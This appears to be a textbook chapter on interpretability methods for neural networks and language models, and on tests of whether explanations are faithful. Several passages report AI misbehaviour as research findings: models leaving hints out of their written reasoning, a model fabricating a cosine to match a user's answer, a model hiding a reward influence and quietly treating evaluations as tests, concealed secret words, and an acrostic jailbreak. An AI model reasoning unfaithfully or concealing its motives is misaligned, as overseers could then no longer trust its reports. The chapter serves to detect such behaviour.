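Attributions connect a network's output to its input or its training data, but they leave out the steps in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Integrated gradients might show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered most, but a developer still would not know whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised sentences in which Dallas and Austin appear together. If it had only memorised sentences, it would probably fail on small towns that people rarely mention alongside their state capital.

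Any intermediate step has to be somewhere in the model's activations. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers. Each layer reads these lists, computes something from them and adds the result to them. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In early layers, a list encodes little more than the token itself, but in later layers it may encode concepts that aren't in the prompt, such as Texas.

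A single number in the list is rarely meaningful on its own. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) notes that most neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, which are particular combinations of many numbers, as TCAV does for image networks.

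### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects one concept in a model's activations. As in TCAV, developers train it on examples with and without the concept, but they then use its output directly to judge new prompts. A probe for harmful requests calculates w · h + b, the log-odds that a request is harmful, where h is the list of activations from one layer and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For example, if the list had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 1) and b = −1 would give log-odds of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, or a probability of 0.73.

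Probes need little enough compute to run on every request. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe two limits of probes. Like TCAV, a probe covers only a concept that a researcher chose in advance. It may also recover information that the model encodes but does not use. For instance, a probe might correctly detect that a user is angry even though the anger has no effect on the reply.

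### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses some information, developers can change its activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another.

Suppose a developer wants to know which part of the model carries the information about the state. Her clean prompt mentions Dallas. Her corrupted prompt replaces Dallas with Oakland, which changes the right answer from Austin to Sacramento. On each prompt, she subtracts the model's score for "Sacramento" from its score for "Austin" and gets 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. She then reruns the corrupted prompt, but replaces one component's output with its value from the clean prompt. The difference rises to 2.0.

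share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4

The component restores 75% of the effect of changing the city, but the other components don't necessarily account for the remaining 25%. If two components carry the same information and either is enough, each might restore 75%. If the model needs both, patching either one alone might restore nothing. It helps to also run the test in reverse, copying the corrupted activation into the clean run to see how much of the difference disappears.

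The result also depends on which two prompts are used. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so patching between them can't reveal which components represent the request for a capital. The developer would need a second pair to find those components, perhaps with one prompt asking for the capital and the other for the largest city.

A full search needs one run for each component at each position, or thousands of runs for a long prompt. Gradients can approximate the effects much faster, but with some error. Developers can also push a model in a chosen direction by adding a vector to its activations, which is called steering. They can also remove a direction to see what the model can no longer do.

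### Sparse autoencoders

Both probing and patching require some idea of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find the directions without labels. It rewrites an activation h as a combination of learned features, most of which are inactive at any moment:

f = max(0, W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f contains the strength of each learned feature, and there are usually many more learned features than numbers in h. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction. W_enc is another matrix, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

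loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few learned features are active for any one token. The columns of W_dec usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and the columns enormous.

A researcher or another language model labels a learned feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. A plausible label is only weak evidence, and researchers have used networks with random weights as a control.

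The penalty can also produce learned features that don't match the model's own. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an activation is (3, 4), where the first number stands for "red" and the second for "car". Two learned features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce it exactly, with strengths of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 0.7. One learned feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) also reproduces it exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 0.5. If red cars are common in the data, training may therefore produce a learned feature for "red car" even though the model represents the colour and the object separately.

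### Whether sparse autoencoders beat plain probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. The sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which need little compute. Because of this and similar work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

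*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. They also seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods.

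These tests mostly concern concepts that already have labelled examples. A post about the probing work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says the results are not very important to anyone who only wants to discover learned features. It adds that using the same layer for every task probably hurt the sparse autoencoders more than the baselines. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such tests may underestimate the value of sparse autoencoders in real use, because the labels are clean and the data changes little between training and testing. Anthropic has continued the research, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

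The evidence favours a probe for a developer who knows what she wants to detect and has examples of it. It doesn't settle how she should look for problems nobody has thought of.

### Attribution graphs

Finding that "Texas" is active somewhere in the model doesn't show what made it active or what it led to. An attribution graph traces these connections for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku as follows:

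1. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process each position separately. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts what those parts will output. This one had 30 million learned features.
2. For each prompt, they added error terms to make up the gap between the imitation and the original. They copied the attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions, from the original model.
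3. They calculated how much each active learned feature contributed to later ones and to the output.
4. They removed the weak connections and grouped related learned features by hand.
5. They suppressed these groups in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" group, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. Replacing "Texas" with the "California" group from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". So the model did identify the state, but it also had a shortcut, which appeared in the graph as a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

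In another prompt, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Learned features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model write a second line ending in "habit" instead. The researchers found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

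Some of the explanations also led to new predictions. One prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. The model began to comply and refused only at the start of its second sentence. The graph suggested that starting a new sentence gave the model a chance to refuse, so the researchers predicted that forbidding punctuation would delay the refusal. Forbidding it did make the trick somewhat more effective. However, the graph left out an important part of the mechanism, which ran through attention patterns that the method copies from the model without explaining.

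Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model did. Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. When the researchers suppressed a group of features, their procedure held earlier layers at the values the graph implied, so effects in those layers had to match the graph. A change in the final output is better evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

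### Reading activations as single words

Gurnee and colleagues read activations as lists of words, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in an activation would change the model's final activations, at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ the position where it has an effect. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by the matrix J_ℓ, rescale it and apply the model's final matrix, which gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it were the last, so it works less well in earlier layers.

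On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Each token has its own direction in the lens, so the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations without changing the rest, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, swapping produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

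To check whether the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", the researchers compared exchanging the intermediate concepts with exchanging the answers at different depths. Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which suggests that the model used them before it had computed the answer.

The lens captures at most 10% of an activation's variance, but that part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into the part the lens can read, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the readable part for another item's, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

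Even a word that the lens finds may have no effect on a particular task. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens for both tasks, so a developer who read only the lens's output might have concluded that this representation controlled the language of the continuation.

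*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports tests on 19 other language models, with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens direction halfway through the model made that word the top prediction for 92–100% of the words tested. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of the words, but the figure rose to 98.7% when the researchers added the direction at a later layer. These results confirm that the directions can steer many models, but not the broader claim that models reason through them.

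The lens has other limits. It can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how words relate, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that training might turn a harmful behaviour into a routine that bypasses the part of the activations the lens reads.

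### Translating activations into sentences

Other methods train a language model to describe activations in full sentences. An activation oracle learns from activations paired with questions and known answers, and can then answer questions such as "What language is this text in?" The developer has to know what to ask, and the question may suggest an answer.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

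loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Both copies first practise on summaries of the text that the model had read up to that point, which keeps the descriptions readable. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for writing text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. This share rose from 0.3–0.4 after the practice stage to 0.6–0.8.

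The method helped Anthropic trace a fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

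The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring positions. They advise using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model acting as judge used each description the autoencoders produced to answer questions about the original text and to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. It also checked each claim in the description against the original text.

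| Model explained | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be useful even when most of its claims are unsupported. For a source text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave several invented names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", that were close enough to the real one to help identify it. An unsupported claim might also describe something in the activation that is not in the text, such as a guess about the user, so the last column does not measure how often claims about the model's internal state are wrong.

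When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. Lek and colleagues then tried a different reward, based on the whole range of activations that a description could fit. This reward limited the increase in unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in usefulness.

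Part of the problem is that training rewards accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. If the verbalizer wrote "a letter from 1920" whenever the model had detected sarcasm, the reconstructor could learn this code and recover the activation perfectly, although the description would be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against codes like "a letter from 1920", which would still work in French.

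*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another objection, that a verbalizer may mostly reproduce the nearby text. The developer already has that text, so the description would add nothing.

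One way to reduce this problem is to describe the difference between two models that have read the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on models that had been given a secret word and trained to conceal it. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. On the harder task of detecting whether narrow training had made a model broadly harmful, the method beat a baseline that saw only the models' outputs, but it did not beat the best existing methods.

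### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation, and developers can read it without special tools. It can also be part of the calculation, because the model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next ones. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this in Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the strongest lens directions from its activations, its performance on school mathematics problems suffered much less if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly.

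But a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A developer who found no mention of a hint therefore had little reason to conclude that the hint had played no part.

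Lindsey and colleagues traced one example of this. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. The attribution graph showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning led to those instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested, and the graph matched the written steps.

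In a newer case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then edited those descriptions to replace the reward with a penalty for even numbers, and used the edit to change the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often, so the descriptions had captured something that affected its choice.

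The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such signs for more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. But on a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, its written reasoning showed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Developers therefore have reason to check both the descriptions and the written reasoning.

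In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra.

Šekrst and Geld compare a model's written reasoning with verbalized activations, which are descriptions in words of the model's internal activity. In both cases, training produces words that accompany a process, and people then take those words as a report on the process. Verbalized activations may reveal something the written reasoning omits, but they need checking too.

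### Full or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of a language model anyone can hope to understand. Lindsey and colleagues aim to reverse engineer the model, and think that work on the known limits of their methods can close the remaining gaps. They prefer tools that make few assumptions, because models may develop mechanisms that nobody would have guessed. They also want broad coverage for safety reasons, because if a method misses much of what a model does, its failure to find a dangerous mechanism is only weak evidence that there is none.

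Their own results are a reason to adopt a more modest aim. They found most consistently that the mechanisms are complex even for simple prompts, and apparently only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe them faithfully. A complete graph might be no more use to a developer than the list of paths through several hundred trees was to the loan officer. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests or find the cause of Russian replies can instead choose a tool for that task and measure whether it works. Smith and colleagues judged sparse autoencoders this way and turned to other work when probes did better. Gurnee and colleagues similarly present their lens as a useful addition to other methods and do not claim that monitoring with it would be sufficient.

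Partial understanding seems the more realistic aim for now, and it is enough to answer many of a developer's questions. One successful swap of "Texas" for "California" is good evidence that the model used the state to answer a particular prompt. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because the goal could lie in the error terms, in the attention patterns or in the three-quarters of prompts where the method gave no satisfying insight.

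## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, so developers need tests that a wrong explanation is likely to fail. A developer can run five such tests in order. Passing all five makes an explanation more credible but doesn't prove it correct.

### Randomize the model

The developer replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and explains the same prediction again. This erases everything the network learned about dogs, so the explanation should change. If it stays the same, it can't be describing anything the network learned.

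Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

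Judging by eye how much the map had changed was unreliable. The integrated gradients method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a bird's outline stayed visible in the map even after the researchers had randomized several groups of layers. But when they included the signs of the credits, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. Developers should therefore compare the maps' numerical values, including their signs.

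Boosted trees have no weights to randomize, but another version of the test works for any model. The developer shuffles the outcomes in the training data, trains a new model on the shuffled data and compares the two models' explanations. If a lender's chart of important features looked the same after shuffling, the chart could not be showing what the model had learned about who repays.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) disputed what the weight test measures in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. A faithful map should change only partly when the upper layers become random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay blank in the map. Guided backpropagation also did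 much better than plain or integrated gradients when the researchers covered parts of images with blurred patches, which reverses the ranking from the randomization test.

The test result also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a saliency map may highlight the digit even for an untrained network, and a correct map for a trained network would highlight it too. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group, in this case the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for this network but both objects for an untrained one. It therefore passed the test on these pictures after failing it on ordinary ones.

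*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposed two repairs. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other randomizes all the weights and measures whether the explanation becomes more complex, which avoids comparing two maps for similarity.

The test is still a good way to reject a method. If a method produces the same map for trained and untrained networks, on pictures where the two should respond to different things, the developer should not use that method. But a larger change in the map is not evidence of a better method.

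### Delete the top-ranked features

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.90 that a photograph shows a dog. A developer blanks out the tenth of the pixels that a heat map ranks highest, and the probability falls to 0.45. Blanking out any tenth of the pixels might have had the same effect, so she also tries a random tenth in the original photograph, and the probability falls to 0.80. The drop was 0.45 for the highlighted pixels and 0.10 for the random ones, so the highlighted pixels affect the network's output more than most. If the two drops had been about equal, the map would have failed the test.

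A heat map usually highlights connected patches, and deleting one large patch may affect a network differently from deleting scattered pixels. The random deletions should therefore have the same size and shape as the highlighted area, and the developer should try many positions to see how much the drop in the network's score varies. For tabular data, she can replace the deleted values with other applicants' values instead of leaving them blank.

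As with occlusion, the network may also lose confidence because its training images had no such holes. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tried to correct this with a procedure called remove and retrain, or ROAR. A program deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with holes, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Since results vary between training runs, the procedure trains five networks for each method and each share of pixels deleted.

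However, the retrained networks are different from the one the developer wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that retraining mostly indicates whether a method has found the key features of the dataset. If the original network recognises dogs by their faces, a new one trained on pictures without faces might learn to use tails. It would then remain accurate even though the map was right about the original. The shape of the deleted area could also reveal the answer, if it has the outline of a dog.

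These scores can be hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the procedure to a set of small photographs. When integrated gradients or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Either the methods had ranked the pixels badly or the remaining pixels contained the same information. Methods with smoother maps did better, and smoothing the map from the paper's own method improved its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms that the procedure favours blurry maps and finds the same bias in a related test called ROAD.

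Deleting features without retraining tests the network being explained, but on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Retraining on the altered inputs fixes this but produces a different network. If deleting the highlighted features hurts performance more than deleting random ones in both tests, the evidence for the explanation is fairly strong. If this happens only without retraining, the developer should check whether the remaining features duplicate the deleted information and try other ways of replacing the deleted values.

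### Plant a known cause

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a model's decisions on ordinary data, but a developer can test an explanation method on data she has altered so that she does know it. A developer at a lender could copy the records of past loans, add a column of meaningless codes, and change the outcome to "default" for every loan with code 7. After training a model on the copy, she changes the code on a few applications to check that the model has learned to use it. She then applies the explanation method to the scores of applicants with code 7. The method fails if it ranks the code low or attributes much of the score to a column that the model ignores.

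The espresso pictures also had a planted cause. The network could reliably name the right object only by using the espresso and ignoring the baboon, so Yona and Greenfeld knew that a correct map should highlight the espresso. The maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation did so. Chen, Benton and colleagues also planted causes by giving language models hints, and the models' written reasoning usually didn't mention them.

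Planted causes tend to be simple and strong, so a method that finds one may still miss subtler influences. For example, SHAP would easily find a code that always leads to default, but if the code led to default only in combination with a certain postcode, SHAP would divide the credit between the two. It helps to plant several causes, including a combination of features and a feature that another nearly duplicates.

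### Repeat the explanation

LIME and other sampling methods can vary from run to run, so the developer should run the explanation several times without changing anything. She should then try other reasonable baselines and tiny changes to the input, such as $10 more income. The explanation fails if its main reasons change while the model's output stays almost the same. A different baseline may legitimately change the credits, as in the earlier comparison with all applicants and with approved ones, but she then has to say which question she is answering.

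Running an explanation method again without changes shows how much its results normally vary. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model fixed and replaced the exact values of a continuous feature with bins. With five or more bins, LIME's rankings changed no more than they did between two unchanged runs. A developer who compared only one run before and one run after might have attributed LIME's normal variation to the bins. SHAP's credits changed substantially for up to 94% of cases without any change in the predicted class, although the ranking of the most important feature was more stable than the size of the credits.

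An attacker can also make explanations unstable on purpose. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews work in which changes too small for a person to see altered an image's saliency map in almost any way the attacker wanted. But stability alone is little evidence that an explanation is true of the model, because a program that gave "income" as the reason for every decision would be perfectly stable.

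### When methods disagree

Many developers compare several methods as a further check. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Most compared the top five to ten features, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They didn't expect the numbers to match, because LIME's weights and SHAP's credits measure different things.

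The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan score, where + means a feature raised the score and − means it lowered it.

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Arrears (−) | Savings (+) |
| 3 | Months in job (−) | Home ownership (−) |
| 4 | Existing debts (−) | Arrears (−) |
| 5 | Age (+) | Number of credit cards (−) |

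The lists share two of their five features, income and arrears, so *feature agreement* is 0.4. Only income has the same rank in both, so *rank agreement* is 0.2. Only arrears has the same sign in both, so *sign agreement* is also 0.2. No feature has both the same rank and the same sign, so *signed rank agreement* is 0.

The other two measures compare how the explanations rank a set of features chosen by the developer. Suppose she chooses income, arrears and savings. SHAP and LIME both rank income first, but SHAP ranks arrears above savings and LIME ranks savings above arrears. Two of the three pairs are in the same order, so *pairwise rank agreement* is 0.67. The *rank correlation* between the two orderings is 0.5.

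These scores depend heavily on the number of features. Two lists of five features picked at random from forty would average a feature agreement of about 0.13, so 0.4 is better than chance. With only seven features to pick from, two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists would average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features for their main comparison on the COMPAS data, which helps explain why the feature agreement scores there looked better than the scores on stricter measures.

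Researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. In photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked segments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels. Random sampling is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers generally used enough samples for each method's results to stabilize.

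Some of the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input, but methods from different pairs disagreed on the COMPAS data. The first pair measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, while the second pair estimates how much each feature contributes to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only when methods share a baseline, a way of filling in missing features and a set of altered inputs. It advises developers to check first that both methods explain the same output and use features of the same size, such as pixels or segments.

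Participants in a second study by Krishna and colleagues rarely made such checks. The researchers showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and the product of gradient and input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition selects the most plausible explanation, which a faithfulness test is supposed to avoid.

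Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements in their own work with arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Explanations still differ in newer studies. In a credit-risk model described in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. Owning a home, the most important feature under LIME, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions. The attributions differed between models, but this need not be an error, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

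Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead, because two methods that share a false assumption may make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much. A developer who gets matching explanations from such a model still has to test whether they are true. When methods disagree, she can run the deletion and planted-cause tests on each instead of choosing the one she likes.

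### Predict new outputs

The fifth test is the forward simulation described earlier, in which people use explanations to predict new outputs. The explanations fail if these people predict no better than people who saw only past inputs and outputs, or than people who saw random explanations.

Researchers use a second model for this test when they have thousands of explanations to check, as with the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave a language model up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked it for a short description of the feature. Another copy of the model then read the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The description's score was the fraction of correct predictions, so 90 correct predictions would score 0.90,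 and guessing would score about 0.50.

Using a description to predict when a learned feature is active is easier than predicting the behaviour of the network being explained. The description may be exactly right about when the feature is active without covering its effect on the output. A high score on this test also doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training, so researchers began to run the test on random networks.

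### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the randomization test to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on versions with random weights, then had a language model describe the learned features and predict where they would be active. The prediction scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one.

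The scores carried some information. In a further control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Without this noise, even a random network receives the same numbers each time "bank" appears, and its layers may preserve that regularity. Its sparse autoencoder can then find a feature that is active on "bank" and easy to describe. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers, a difference the usual score does not measure.

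Heap and colleagues cite other studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In earlier work, the scores separated the two when the networks had a single layer. In another study, researchers using sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because the concepts in language are already rare and distinct in the input.

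Korznikov and colleagues combined a planted-cause test with a random control. For the planted-cause test, they built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They made some directions much rarer than others, as in real text. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but another design found only three of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the directions a network uses.

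The control used sparse autoencoders trained on real language models, with some parts of the autoencoders kept random. In one version, the directions of the features had to stay close to their random starting points. These features scored 0.88 on the description test, compared with 0.90 for features from ordinary training. This version also matched or beat ordinary training at editing single facts, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

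Directions that stayed "close to random" could still change considerably during training. The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so training could determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length. When they fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Some of the tests can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones. At one setting, however, fixed and trained directions both scored 0.70 on detecting a concept from a single learned feature.

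Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders fail. Developers can respond by training a random control whenever they train a sparse autoencoder and reporting both scores, since an interpretability score of 0.90 is much less impressive if the control scores 0.88.

### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Suppose an explanation passes every test and correctly identifies arrears as the main reason for a refusal. The developer still doesn't know whether the arrears record is wrong, whether arrears predict default among people like this applicant, or whether she should change the model. These questions depend on the data and the world, but the tests only compare the explanation with the model.

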